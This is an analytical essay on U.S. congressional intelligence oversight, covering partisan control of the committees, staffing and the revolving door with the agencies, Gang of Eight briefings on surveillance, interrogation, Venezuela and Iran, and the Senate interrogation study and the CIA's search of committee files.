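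There is also a good case that party rivalry strengthens oversight. The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in a 2006 article, *Separation of Parties, Not Powers*, that Congress checks a president mainly when the other party controls it, because members of the president's own party share his political fate, despite the framers' hopes for rivalry between the branches. The political scientists Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler later studied more than a century of congressional investigations and found that the House investigated the executive branch much more when different parties controlled the House and the presidency. Party rivalry also takes no effort to create, and an agency can't easily weaken it with dinners and briefings.

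In September 2019, when Schiff was chair, the intelligence agencies' inspector general told the committee about a whistleblower's complaint that turned out to concern Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The acting director of national intelligence would not hand it over, so Schiff subpoenaed it, and the committee had it before the end of the month. A year earlier, as the senior minority member, Schiff could only have asked Nunes, then the chair, to issue the subpoena.

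The drawback is that this opposition depends on election results. Since 2017, the House committee's chair has belonged to the president's party in every other two-year Congress.

| Years | President | Committee chair | Opposing party in the chair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | Trump (Republican) | Nunes (Republican) | No |
| 2019–2020 | Trump | Schiff (Democrat) | Yes |
| 2021–2022 | Biden (Democrat) | Schiff | No |
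| 2023–2024 | Biden | Turner (Republican) | Yes |
| 2025–2026 | Trump | Crawford (Republican) | No |
| From January 2027 | Trump | Himes (Democrat) | Yes |

An administration that takes office with a friendly House majority can start its most doubtful programs right away and have about two years before an election could bring in a hostile committee chair. By then the agency will have spent money and hired people, which makes a program harder to stop. The opposition may also want to have the program available if its own candidate wins the presidency.

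Rival parties may not look for the most important problems. They have the strongest motive to find conduct that embarrasses the president or mistreats their own side, as Republicans did with the Page warrants. Neither party has much reason to look for a dangerous technical decision that would embarrass both of them or that voters would not understand. The public can also easily dismiss partisan critics, even when the critics are correct.

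Some foreign legislatures try to give the opposition a permanent role by having it chair an oversight panel. The Senate committee does a weaker version of this by giving the minority party the vice chairmanship. On the House committee, the minority party gains real power only by winning control of the House.

### The new majorities of 2027

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take over in January. Himes has said that as chair he will investigate retaliatory firings, the administration's relationships with intelligence contractors, and covert efforts overseas. In the Senate, Democrats will control confirmation hearings for the heads of the security agencies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dem lawmakers vow inquest into CISA cuts, intel policy*). Himes did not tell Reuters how the inquiries would proceed, and the plans he described included no change in who picks the members or what the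 minority can do.

Appointments will now depend on two leaders who took opposite sides in earlier disputes. House Democrats have nominated Jeffries for Speaker, according to PBS News' *Democrats nominate Hakeem Jeffries to become House speaker, a historic first* (2026). Republicans have chosen Jim Jordan to lead the minority, according to CBS News' *With Jim Jordan as leader, House Republicans signal they're ready to fight*. In 2021 Pelosi, then Speaker, rejected Jordan from the select committee investigating the January 6 attack on the Capitol. Jeffries protested when McCarthy rejected Schiff and Swalwell, and if the House elects him Speaker, he will have the same power to reject Jordan's nominees.

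Each new House adopts its rules when it first meets, and the committee then adopts its own. A new majority has little reason to give up powers it has just won, even if it resented them while in the minority. If Democrats keep the current rules, Himes will be able to issue subpoenas over Republican objections. If they also win the presidency and keep the House in 2028, their chair could use the same rules to shut down an investigation of their own administration.

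## Staff who serve the committee and staff who serve one member

Members of the intelligence committees depend much more on committee staff than most legislators do, because few other people may read the classified documents. Most legislators can hand a long report to an aide or call a professor.

The Senate committee's rules, printed in the Congressional Record, also require anyone who takes a classified document out for official business to return it to the committee's secure rooms for the night. Aftergood (2013), in *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee*, quotes a 1992 article by Mary Sturtevant, then one of the committee's budget aides. Busy senators, she wrote, could read a document in their own offices only while one of the committee's security staff was present. Otherwise an aide might brief them orally, frequently "on the fly and without benefit of note-taking".

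Aides in a senator's own office could seldom help with committee work. Rosenblum, in *Shedding the Veneer of Non-Partisanship on the House Intel Committee*, recalls working in a senator's office on loan from the executive branch. He was a former CIA officer with a very high clearance, but he could not find out what his senator did in the committee for several hours each week. As late as 2019, Senator Chris Murphy proposed an amendment to let each senator who oversees secret programs have one personal aide cleared for Sensitive Compartmented Information. He withdrew it, according to POGO (2020), a watchdog group.

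All this gives committee staff unusual influence. Sturtevant wrote that a handful of budget aides made most of the detailed recommendations to cut, enlarge or create programs, and that members then decided on them. An agency that wins over those aides can get much of what it wants without persuading the members, who may never notice.

### How the Senate committee got both kinds of staff

Committees hire nonpartisan staff for their professional skill, to serve all the members. A single member or party chooses designated staff, who answer to whoever chose them.

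According to Snider's *The Agency and the Hill*, a history the CIA published in 2008, the Senate committee had both kinds of staff from the start. In 1976 the chairman and vice chairman hired most of a "unified" staff, which was supposed to serve both parties. Each senator could also name one aide, who worked for the committee and also looked after that senator's interests. The head of the CIA could comment on candidates but not reject them.

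Fourteen of the new committee's first staff members, including the staff director, came from the Church Committee and had just investigated the intelligence agencies. But its budget director, Daniel Childs, came from the office that handled the agencies' joint budget, and he became the CIA's comptroller in 1982.

Senators still had designated aides in 1992, when Sturtevant wrote. The custom had apparently weakened or lapsed by 2004, since the Congressional Research Service described that year's rules on designated aides as a new arrangement and said it was unclear how they would work. The 9/11 Commission had just recommended the opposite, a nonpartisan staff that worked for the whole committee rather than for individual members.

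The U.S. Senate's 2004 resolution instead guaranteed every member of the committee a designated aide. The committee gives these aides desks in its own rooms and pays them from extra money, so they don't use up the budget for other staff. The vice chairman is also guaranteed 40 percent of the personnel money, which added a second kind of designated staff, who answer to a party.

The committee's current rules nevertheless describe the staff as working "for the Committee as a whole". The staff must help the minority write its dissents as fully as they help the majority, and the minority's staff director may see all the files. The chairman and vice chairman approve new staff jointly, but either can put an appointment to a committee vote, so a united majority can hire someone over the vice chairman's objection.

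The 2004 resolution gives designated aides only the same access as other staff, "as determined by the Chairman and Vice Chairman". If those two decide that only a few aides need to know about a program, a skeptical senator may have to read a highly technical file alone.

### Separate party staffs in the House

The House committee never adopted a unified staff. From 1977 the chair and the senior minority member each hired their own, and within two years the committee had about 20 staff members. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Funding for the House and Senate, 108th Congress*, the House generally tries to give the minority at least a third of each committee's staff and money. The Senate committee guarantees its minority 40 percent.

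Separate staffs let the minority prepare its own case. In 2018 each party on the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence could write its own memo about the Carter Page warrants. Under the committee's current rules, the senior minority member also picks a lawyer to question witnesses in depositions. But the chair, after consulting the minority, decides which staff carry out an investigation.

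Relations between the two staffs became so bad in early 2018 that Devin Nunes, then the chair, reportedly ordered a wall built through their shared office space. Rosenblum thought this might be for the best, because it would at least make clear who worked for whom.

House members who disagree with their own party's leader on the committee have no committee staff who answer to them. Some reformers have proposed giving members designated aides like the Senate's. CNAS doubted that this would work, because representatives face election every two years, the committee is large, and few people in the House wanted the change. The short terms are a weak objection, since representatives build good relationships with the aides in their own offices. The committee's size is a better objection, since the House would have to recruit, clear and find space for 27 more aides, one for each member. But the committee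 is short of staff anyway, so the new aides would also help fix that.

### Who can afford to find a fault

Nonpartisan staff can spend years learning one subject, such as satellites, and stay after the members who hired them leave. This is especially useful to a committee whose members have term limits. But somebody has to supervise the staff. Rosenblum, who joined the Senate committee's staff in 2005, says that calling the staff nonpartisan meant that everyone technically worked for the chairman.

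Rosenblum formally reported to an openly partisan manager from the other party who, he recalls, wanted him to start partisan investigations so that they would look nonpartisan. Senators protected him when he resisted. He also remembers supposedly nonpartisan managers trying to block full reviews of the Iraq war and the treatment of detainees, which received too few resources. Rosenblum later served in the Obama administration, and the managers might describe these events differently. Still, an aide without a protector would have had good reason to comply.

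A designated aide always has a protector, the member the aide serves. If the chairman and vice chairman both support a program, the aide of a senator who doubts it may be the only staff member with a reason to spend weeks looking for its faults. Party staff can play a similar role when the parties disagree. Just Security's *A Mid-Life Crisis for Senate Intelligence?* (2026) recounts how the Democratic staff continued the Senate committee's study of CIA interrogation alone after Republicans withdrew.

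Designated aides also tend to know less about any one program, because each has to follow everything that interests their senator. A simple calculation suggests that several readers can make up for this. Suppose a shared specialist has a 40 percent chance of missing or excusing a serious fault, and a designated aide has a 70 percent chance. If three designated aides read the file independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, which is slightly better than the specialist. A committee with the specialist and all three aides would miss the fault about 14 percent of the time.

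The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Three aides who all trained at the CIA will probably excuse the same things. Designated aides may also look mainly for faults that help their senator's party. So a committee needs to know where its staff worked before, as well as who hires them.

### How many came from the agencies

In *Spooks on the Hill*, written for the newspaper company McClatchy, Johnson and Wieder (2017) tried to count the former intelligence employees on both staffs. Leaving out clerks, administrative staff and spokespeople, they counted 132 people who had worked for the Senate committee between 2001 and 2017 and 135 who had worked for the House committee. More than 50 of the Senate group and nearly 50 of the House group had worked in intelligence, over a third of each. More than 40 had been at the CIA.

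The true share is probably higher. The reporters relied on public traces such as LinkedIn profiles and congressional records, and people with secret careers leave fewer of them. In dozens of cases, the reporters could not tell what someone had done before. Former staff members' recollections also suggest a higher share. Eric Chapman, who worked for the Senate committee from 2007 to 2011, guessed that half his colleagues were former intelligence employees. Mieke Eoyang, who worked for the House committee at about the same time, estimated two-thirds to three-quarters. One former staff director said "all but a couple" of his professional staff had come from the agencies.

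Some people see the former insiders as an asset. They already have clearances and, as the security expert Arthur Rizer told Johnson and Wieder, they "know where the bodies are buried". Eoyang, who had never worked for an intelligence agency, found that agency witnesses would answer a question only if it was exactly right. Former insiders knew whom to call for the information. Refusing to hire them might make a committee more independent, but it might also make the committee easier to fool.

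The opposing view is that staff who come from the agencies bring the agencies' assumptions with them. Patrick Eddington, a former CIA analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, said the committees had become "cheerleaders". Eoyang worried about colleagues who had favorite programs and contractors. Fred Fleitz, another former CIA analyst, said that a CIA official pressed him in 2009 to go along with the agency's view of Iran's nuclear program, although he had left the agency years earlier and was working for the House committee. The official apparently thought Fleitz's old connection to the agency still mattered, but Fleitz was appalled.

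Aftergood makes the more useful criticism that it is hard to think of anyone who joined the staff after a career in civil liberties, privacy or government accountability. If half of a committee's staff came from the agencies and half from such careers, the two groups could check each other. The problem is worse if nearly all the staff from outside the agencies are newcomers who rely on colleagues from the agencies.

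### Going back to the agency

Some aides return to the agencies, which Eoyang said occasionally caused concern. George Tenet ran the Senate committee's staff and later led the CIA. But moving to an agency does not prove that an aide was lenient toward it. Snider, who had been the committee's general counsel, later investigated the CIA as its inspector general.

Few rules slow these moves. The CIA told McClatchy that it does not let current employees serve on the committees' staffs, but they can resign and be hired the next day. Federal law stops senior congressional aides from lobbying their former committee for a year after they leave. However, it exempts people speaking for the United States, so an aide who has just worked on the CIA's budget can go to the CIA and start defending it to former colleagues.

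A rule making committee aides wait a year or two before joining an agency they had overseen would address moves from the committee to the agencies. Those moves seem more worrying than moves the other way, judging by the Australian nursing-home inspectors who hoped for industry jobs. The rule would also deter some good applicants who want a career in intelligence, and Congress might have to pay more to attract them.

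Outsiders have trouble judging how serious the problem is, partly because staff are not allowed to discuss the committee's work even after they leave. In 2013 the Senate committee stopped Vicki Divoll, its former general counsel, from speaking on the record to a news site about how oversight generally works.

### Small staffs and little outside help

The Senate committee had 40 full-time staff in 1977 and 34 in 2007, according to Zegart. Snider reports that the staff reached 50 within the committee's first two years, so the decline from the peak was steeper. From 1977 to 2007, the Senate Armed Services Committee's staff grew by 59 percent.

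The House committee had about two dozen staff in 2017, not many more than in the late 1970s. The intelligence agencies then had about 107,000 employees, or roughly 4,500 for each committee aide. Fleitz said that when he worked for the committee, between 2006 and 2011, only two people monitored the CIA's budget. He wanted more accountants and lawyers.

Small staffs have to choose what to examine. In 1992 Sturtevant counted about a dozen full-time budget aides across all the committees in both chambers that authorized or funded intelligence. These aides concentrated on new projects and left most continuing programs unexamined. An agency that gets a program through its first year or two can expect much less scrutiny afterward, even if the program has grown or changed.

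Other committees can ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to do some of this work, but intelligence is mostly off limits to GAO. Zegart blames the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department for keeping GAO out of the CIA for more than forty years, but Johnson and Wieder say the intelligence committees themselves decided to keep GAO away from sources and methods.

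Evidence supports both accounts. In 1977 and 1978 Daniel Inouye, the Senate committee's first chairman, pressed the CIA and GAO to agree on terms for audits, but they did not. By 1984 both intelligence committees saw GAO as a potential competitor. When GAO asked the CIA for three intelligence estimates on behalf of another committee, the CIA insisted that the request go through the intelligence committees, and those committees agreed.

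A 2010 law left the terms of GAO's access to the Director of National Intelligence. In a 2011 directive, the director told agencies to cooperate with GAO in general but largely excluded audits of their core work, such as collecting and analyzing intelligence. When Zegart wrote that year, about a thousand GAO employees had Top Secret clearances, but only 73 were cleared for Sensitive Compartmented Information.

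GAO auditors would be harder for an agency to win over than committee aides are, because most of them build their careers examining other parts of the government. They also work for committees across Congress, so the intelligence committees would have to share some control over what the rest of Congress learns if they gave auditors access to secret programs. The committees could accept that and still require auditors to follow the same secrecy rules as their own staff.

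## Gang of Eight briefings on surveillance and interrogation after 2001

Committee staff cannot check a program they don't know about. When presidents consider a program especially sensitive, their officials often brief only a few congressional leaders, who may have to attend without staff. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, George W. Bush's administration used such briefings for the National Security Agency's (NSA) warrantless surveillance and the CIA's brutal interrogation of prisoners, both of which later became notorious.

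### What the law requires

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action as government activity to influence conditions abroad, where the government intends to hide its role. The president must approve each covert action in a document called a finding. Officials must keep both intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", and the president must normally send them the finding before the operation begins. A neighboring section, *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, extends the duty to inform the committees to everything else the agencies do, such as collecting intelligence. Both sections qualify this duty with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods.

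Only the section on covert action contains the Gang of Eight exception. A president may use it after deciding that "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" make it essential. The idea came from Birch Bayh, chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, in 1980. He was furious that President Carter had not told the intelligence committees before trying to rescue American hostages in Iran, and he suggested that future presidents could at least tell a smaller group. Congress adopted the eight-member version later that year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, the exception's sponsors expected the eight leaders to decide when to tell the rest of the committees, under procedures that the committees would write. The committees do not appear to have written those procedures.

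A president can also give no advance notice, but must then inform the full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. During the Iran-contra affair, Ronald Reagan withheld a finding for ten months. In 1991 congressional negotiators wrote that "timely" meant within a few days. President George H. W. Bush said he expected to meet that standard but claimed a constitutional right to wait longer.

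Congress tightened the rules for limited notice in 2010:

- The president must put the reasons for limiting notice in writing.
- Every other member of the two committees must learn that a limited notice exists and receive a general description of it.
- Within 180 days, the president must either open the finding to both committees or give the eight leaders a new statement of reasons, and must do so again every 180 days.
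- The president must keep a record of which members received the notice, and when.

The law does not require a record of what officials said or how members replied.

For sensitive intelligence collection, officials often brief just four people, the chairs and senior minority members of the two committees. The Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* found no basis for this practice in statute or in either committee's rules.

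### How a briefing can co-opt

Suppose officials invite the senior minority member of an intelligence committee to the White House for an hour, describe a program that is already running, and say that government lawyers have approved it. The member is not a lawyer or an engineer and cannot bring one. Without notes, the member will struggle to tell whether the next briefing contradicts this one. The member also cannot ask others on the committee whether they share a doubt, because the others don't know the program exists.

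Members don't vote on the program, either. The 1980 law specified that Congress had no power to approve or veto a covert action. So the member asks a few questions and leaves, and the officials remember that nobody objected. If the program later becomes public, the president can say that Congress knew. The member must then either defend the program, which is often easier, or explain years of silence.

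Members of the Gang of Eight can therefore share responsibility for a program without having the influence that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had.

Most of these restrictions are customs. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* notes that the supposed ban on telling committee colleagues seems to be "more a matter of convention than a binding requirement". But a leader who ignores the custom risks being accused of leaking and may be told less next time. Silvestre Reyes, who chaired the House committee from 2007, said he could not bring lawyers or experts to restricted briefings under Bush because the administration "called the shots".

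### Warrantless surveillance

In October 2001 Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without court orders. On October 25, officials briefed the four leaders of the intelligence committees: Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi from the House, and Bob Graham and Richard Shelby from the Senate. Graham later said he had left the briefing thinking that officials were describing a change in technology, not in policy.

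Jay Rockefeller, the Senate committee's vice chairman, attended a briefing on July 17, 2003, with three other committee leaders. That day he handwrote a letter to Vice President Dick Cheney, saying he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and, without staff or counsel, felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms.

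Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, after *The New York Times* exposed the program and Bush said officials had briefed congressional leaders "more than a dozen times". Rockefeller said the administration had never addressed his concerns or given members a chance to approve or disapprove. Pat Roberts, the committee's chairman, replied that senators had plenty of tools for influencing the executive branch and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools".

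Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have told committee colleagues, opposed the NSA's funding or kept writing letters. But telling colleagues would have broken the conditions of the briefing, and Rockefeller could not have explained any opposition to the funding. The letter is good evidence both that Rockefeller had doubts in 2003 and that a written doubt, known only to the people running the program, did not change it.

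Lawyers inside the executive branch had more effect. The Justice Department at first relied on one attorney, John Yoo, to judge whether the program was legal. After he left in 2003, two colleagues read his work and found serious flaws. In March 2004, Deputy Attorney General James Comey, standing in for the hospitalized John Ashcroft, refused to certify part of the program as lawful.

On March 10, the day before the authorization expired, Cheney and other officials met the Gang of Eight. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, testified in 2007 that they had told the leaders about Comey's objection and that the consensus in the room was to continue anyway. Rockefeller and Pelosi denied there was such a consensus. Tom Daschle, the Senate Democratic leader in 2004, did not remember the meeting and doubted it had happened. Gonzales had written notes on the meeting a few days later, at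 the president's direction, but the two sides had no agreed record of it.

The White House used the alleged consensus that same night, when Gonzales and Andrew Card, the chief of staff, went to Ashcroft's hospital room to seek his approval. Gonzales testified that they wanted Ashcroft to know what the congressional leaders thought. Ashcroft refused to approve the program, and Bush renewed it without the Justice Department's certification. Bush then changed the program after Comey and other senior officials prepared to resign.

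The inspectors general of five agencies published a joint report on the surveillance in July 2009. They counted 49 briefings for members of Congress and their staff between October 2001 and January 2007, many of them after the program became public. They noted the disagreement over the March 2004 meeting but did not settle it. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA until 2005, told them that nobody at the briefings had suggested stopping the program. Even if that is true, it is weak evidence that members approved, because officials had given them so few ways to judge the program.

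Serious congressional scrutiny began only after the newspaper story. In *And Congress Shall Know the Truth*, Grossman and Simon (2008) use the episode to show how much Congress relies on whistleblowers and the press when its members cannot discuss what they know.

### Interrogation

CIA interrogators waterboarded Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner suspected of working for al-Qaeda, at least 83 times in August 2002. On September 4, agency officials briefed Goss and Pelosi, each accompanied by an aide. They briefed Graham and Shelby later that month.

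In 2009 the CIA gave Congress a list of 40 briefings on interrogation. CIA director Leon Panetta warned when he sent it that it relied on officials' notes and recollections and might not be accurate. According to the list, officials had described to Goss and Pelosi the techniques used on Abu Zubaydah. Pelosi said they had mentioned waterboarding only to say that they were not using it. Goss said he was "slack-jawed" that colleagues could claim not to have understood. When Graham asked the CIA when it had briefed him, the agency gave him four dates, two in April and two in September 2002. Graham, who was famous for recording his days in small notebooks, checked them and found that three of the four briefings had not taken place, and the CIA conceded the mistake.

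The errors about Graham don't prove that Pelosi was right, and Goss's recollection is evidence against her. But even by her own account, she learned in early 2003 that the CIA had used waterboarding, and she sent no protest of her own. She said that a letter from Jane Harman, who had replaced her as the House committee's senior Democrat, was the appropriate response.

Harman wrote to the CIA's general counsel, Scott Muller, on February 10, 2003, five days after her first briefing. She asked whether the president had approved the techniques and whether anyone had examined the policy as carefully as the law. She also urged the agency not to destroy a videotape of Abu Zubaydah, which she called "the best proof that the written record is accurate". Muller replied that it was fair to assume the executive branch had considered policy as well as law, but he did not answer her question about the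 president.

In her letter, Harman identified the tapes as evidence a later investigator would need, though she did not ask the CIA to stop the interrogations. She wrote it years before the Senate committee began its study of the interrogations. A CIA official still had the tapes destroyed in November 2005, and the public did not see Harman's warning until 2008.

The full intelligence committees learned of the interrogation program on September 6, 2006, the day Bush acknowledged it publicly. Democrats won Congress that November, and about a year later members of the two committees added a clause to the intelligence authorization bill restricting the CIA to the Army's interrogation methods. Congress passed the bill, but Bush vetoed it. Wider knowledge of the program within the committees probably helped the clause pass, though the public outcry and the change of majority make it hard to say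 how much.

### The case for telling only eight

The argument for limited notice is strong when lives depend on keeping a short operation secret. The National (2026) reports that the Obama administration briefed the Gang of Eight before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, and the plan stayed secret. Convening two full committees can also take too long for a fast-moving operation.

The argument that limiting notice to Congress prevents leaks gets weaker as more officials learn the secret. Suppose each person who knows it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking it. If 20 people know about a raid, the chance of a leak is about 2 percent, and telling the other 40 members of the two committees raises it to about 6 percent. If 500 people already run a surveillance program, telling the same 40 raises the chance only from about 39 percent to 42 percent. Legislators may leak more than officials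 do, but at least one source for the *Times* story on the NSA was a Justice Department lawyer, Thomas Tamm. The 1991 negotiators seem to have had this comparison in mind, because they expected presidents who limited notice to Congress to restrict knowledge just as tightly within the executive branch.

Supporters also say the eight leaders have enough power to act alone. They can complain to the president or press their committees not to replenish the CIA's contingency fund, which often pays for the early stage of a covert action. Peter Hoekstra, who chaired the House committee from 2004 to 2007, said it was "nuts" for members to claim they could do nothing. He said he had once complained to Bush and got a policy changed. As a Republican chairman dealing with a Republican president, he had more to bargain with than a minority member would have had.

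Precedent is a weaker defense of briefing so few legislators. Officials briefed only four before the intelligence committees existed, and Bayh went along with the practice as chairman, but Congress wrote the later statutes to replace informal arrangements with definite duties.

### Whether officials followed the law

The surveillance briefings are hard to reconcile with the statute. The Gang of Eight exception covers only covert action, which by definition excludes activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence, so it did not apply to the NSA program. Harman made this point in another letter to Bush in January 2006 and called the failure to brief the full committees a continuing violation of the law. The administration's best defense was the "due regard" clause. Congress said in 1980 that this clause might justify withholding "certain sensitive aspects" of a program in extremely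 rare circumstances, but the administration hid the whole program from nearly all the overseers for more than four years.

Whether the law allowed limited notice is harder to judge for interrogation than for surveillance. Dennis Blair, Barack Obama's first director of national intelligence, told the Senate committee that neither program was a covert action and that limited notice was wrong for both, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But Bush had signed a covert-action document in September 2001 authorizing the CIA to capture and detain terrorism suspects. If interrogation was part of that covert action, he could have limited notice to eight legislators. The CIA at first briefed only the committee leaders, who were four of those eight.

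It is unclear how often presidents have followed the other rules. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service said it was an open question whether presidents had given reasons for limiting notice, and whether the eight leaders had ever decided to inform the full committees.

### Venezuela and Iran

In October 2025 President Trump confirmed that he had authorized CIA covert action in Venezuela, which required notice to the committees or the Gang of Eight. His later military operations did not come under the same law, because the government announced them and the definition of covert action excludes traditional military activities. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires presidents to consult Congress before hostilities "in every possible instance" and to report within 48 hours, but it lets them choose which members to consult. Advance notice of these operations to the Gang of Eight was therefore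 mostly a courtesy.

In early November 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told lawmakers in a classified briefing that the United States lacked legal authority to invade Venezuela and oust its president, Nicolás Maduro, two people who attended told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hours later, the Senate rejected a measure to block an attack. American forces captured Maduro on January 3, 2026. Senators had voted after hearing an assurance that held for only about two months, although the plan may have changed after the briefing and the administration called the raid law enforcement.

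Semafor quoted a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, as saying that the administration did not notify the Gang of Eight before the raid. Rubio called it a "trigger-based mission" that depended on conditions officials had to check night after night. He told reporters that officials could not notify members of a raid that might or might not happen in the next two weeks, according to The Washington Times (2026). Trump said that Congress tended to leak. Officials briefed the group two days after the raid.

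The administration gave more notice before attacking Iran. On Tuesday, February 24, Rubio briefed the Gang of Eight for an hour. Michigan Public's *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers* (2026) reports that he phoned them on Friday night and reached seven. The Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (2026) cites a report that the one he didn't reach was Jim Himes, the House committee's senior Democrat. The strikes began early on Saturday, and the Armed Services Committees heard only afterward.

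American and Israeli forces aimed to overthrow Iran's government, but Rubio did not mention at Tuesday's briefing that the administration was considering regime change, according to a *New York Times* account reprinted in The Nightly's *All the President's men*. The briefing gave the leaders notice but left out the most important thing about the war. Himes could still criticize the attack because it was public, and he immediately called it "a war of choice with no strategic endgame". Rockefeller and Harman could not speak as openly about a secret program.

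The administration also restricted what other members received. The office of Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, briefly stopped sending intelligence reports to lawmakers and their staff twice, after earlier strikes on Iran in June 2025 and after Maduro's capture. Her team had accused lawmakers of leaking, according to Banco and Landay (2026), in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*. If an agency can cut off all members over an alleged leak, they have a reason to keep one another quiet.

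### Ways to change limited notice

The House Intelligence Committee tried the most direct reform in 2009, when it voted to let each committee, instead of the president, decide when to restrict a briefing. Obama's advisers threatened a veto, and the House accepted the Senate's milder amendments, which became the 2010 rules. Notifying the full committees would bring in members with different views and let them consult each other. The drawbacks of doing so are greatest for operations like the bin Laden raid, and presidents would probably respond by claiming a constitutional right to tell nobody.

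Letting each member bring one cleared lawyer or other aide would add only eight people. The surveillance case supports this, since two lawyers who read Yoo's opinions found problems that years of briefings had not brought out. But the aide would need to read the legal opinions as well as hear a summary, and the member would need to choose the aide. Goss and Pelosi each had an aide at the September 2002 interrogation briefing, but no written objection followed.

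Congress could also require officials and members to sign a short account of each briefing, with room for objections, and keep it with the finding for later committee leaders and inspectors general to read. This would have settled most of the argument over what Pelosi heard and what the leaders said in March 2004. Some members would write vague objections to protect themselves, but officials could less easily treat silence as consent. In October 2025, Himes and Mark Warner, the Senate committee's vice chairman, put their doubts in writing on another matter. They asked whether intelligence lawyers had independently analyzed the legality of military strikes that intelligence personnel might be assisting, and requested any such analysis (Himes and Warner 2025). A letter like that puts the burden of answering on the agencies, though it cannot compel them to answer.

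A firm expiry date would separate brief operations from lasting programs better than the other changes would. The present 180-day rule allows unlimited renewals. The surveillance and interrogation programs both stayed largely hidden from the full committees for about four years, so under that rule Bush could have kept each one restricted by signing about eight renewals. If limited notice instead ended automatically after 180 days, a president could still protect a raid or a rescue, but the full committees would have learned of both programs by early 2003. Congress would have to apply the deadline to intelligence collection as well as covert action for it to cover a program like the NSA's.

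## The Senate interrogation study and executive pressure on overseers

The Senate Intelligence Committee's toughest investigation examined the CIA interrogations that a few congressional leaders had heard about in 2002 and 2003. Committee staff worked on the study for years, and by the end, employees of both the committee and the CIA had been reported to the Justice Department.

### From destroyed tapes to 6.2 million pages

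In December 2007 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of its early interrogations. Michael Hayden, then the agency's director, assured the committee that written cables were "a more than adequate representation" of the tapes and offered to let members or staff read the cables. Jay Rockefeller, then the chairman, sent two aides, who spent months of nights and weekends reading thousands of them. The aides reported in early 2009 that the CIA had treated prisoners far more harshly than it had told the committee, according to *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*, a speech to the Senate (Feinstein, 2014).

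Dianne Feinstein, who had just become chair, proposed a full review. Vice Chairman Kit Bond agreed, and on March 5, 2009, the committee voted 14 to 1 to begin it.

The committee wanted the documents sent to its own offices, as in earlier investigations. Leon Panetta, the new CIA director, instead offered a reading room in a CIA building in northern Virginia, with a computer network built for the purpose. The committee had some leverage because it had told the agency it would subpoena unredacted documents. The CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014) explains that the agency agreed to provide them, with conditions, to avoid a long court fight.

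In June 2009 Feinstein and Bond asked for a network drive closed to everyone at the CIA except technicians, who would be barred from sharing what they saw. Panetta replied that other CIA staff would also need access to the network to load documents and review anything leaving the building. The two sides never signed a final agreement.

The CIA eventually gave the committee's staff 6.2 million pages without an index, and CIA contractors read each page more than once before the staff could see it. Someone reading 500 pages a day, 250 days a year, would need about 50 years to finish, so the staff relied on a search tool that the CIA supplied.

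In 2010 the CIA removed about 920 documents it had already given the committee. Feinstein said that CIA personnel first denied it, then blamed contractors, then said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied. The agency apologized that May. Its accountability board later said the documents had ended up among the committee's files by mistake, before being screened for executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some advice secret. The CIA returned most of them. Even if the mistake was innocent, the agency could take back evidence without asking the committee because the files were on CIA computers.

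### The Panetta review and the search

Also in 2010, the committee's staff found drafts of what was later called the Panetta review. CIA officers had written them to summarize the documents going to the committee. In the drafts, according to Feinstein, the officers acknowledged significant wrongdoing. Most of the drafts later disappeared from the staff's side of the network too.

The committee approved a 6,300-page study in December 2012. In June 2013, the CIA's official response disputed important findings that Feinstein said the Panetta review had accepted. Her staff then took a printed portion of the review to the committee's safe in the Senate. They blacked out the names and locations that CIA reviewers would have removed, but did not submit the document to those reviewers, although the 2009 letters provided for that step. Feinstein defended their actions by pointing out that the agency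 had already destroyed tapes and withdrawn documents.

In late 2013 Feinstein asked the CIA for the complete review. The agency refused, and some of its lawyers suspected that her staff already had a copy. In January 2014 CIA employees searched the committee's side of the network. The director, John Brennan, told Feinstein and Vice Chairman Saxby Chambliss about the search on January 15. Feinstein sent him 12 questions about it and, by her account, got no answers.

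Two criminal referrals to the Justice Department followed. David Buckley, the CIA's inspector general, referred agency employees. On February 7 the CIA's acting general counsel referred the committee's staff, suggesting that they might have exploited a software flaw. He had been the chief lawyer for the unit that ran the interrogations, and his name appeared in the study more than 1,600 times.

Feinstein made the dispute public in a speech on March 11. She called the report against her staff "a potential effort to intimidate" them and said she was not taking it lightly. The same day, Brennan denied that the CIA had hacked into Senate computers.

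### Two verdicts on the search

Buckley's findings, published in the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014), largely supported Feinstein. Two CIA lawyers and three technicians had improperly entered the Democratic staff's drives or caused others to, and the technicians had shown "a lack of candor" about it. After Brennan ordered a halt, security officers unaware of the order searched all the Democratic staff's emails on the network by keyword and read some. The acting general counsel had based the report against the staff on inaccurate information. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation of either side. Brennan apologized to Feinstein, as Unredacted's *CIA IG Report Shows Agency Spied on Senate Staff After All* (2014) recounts.

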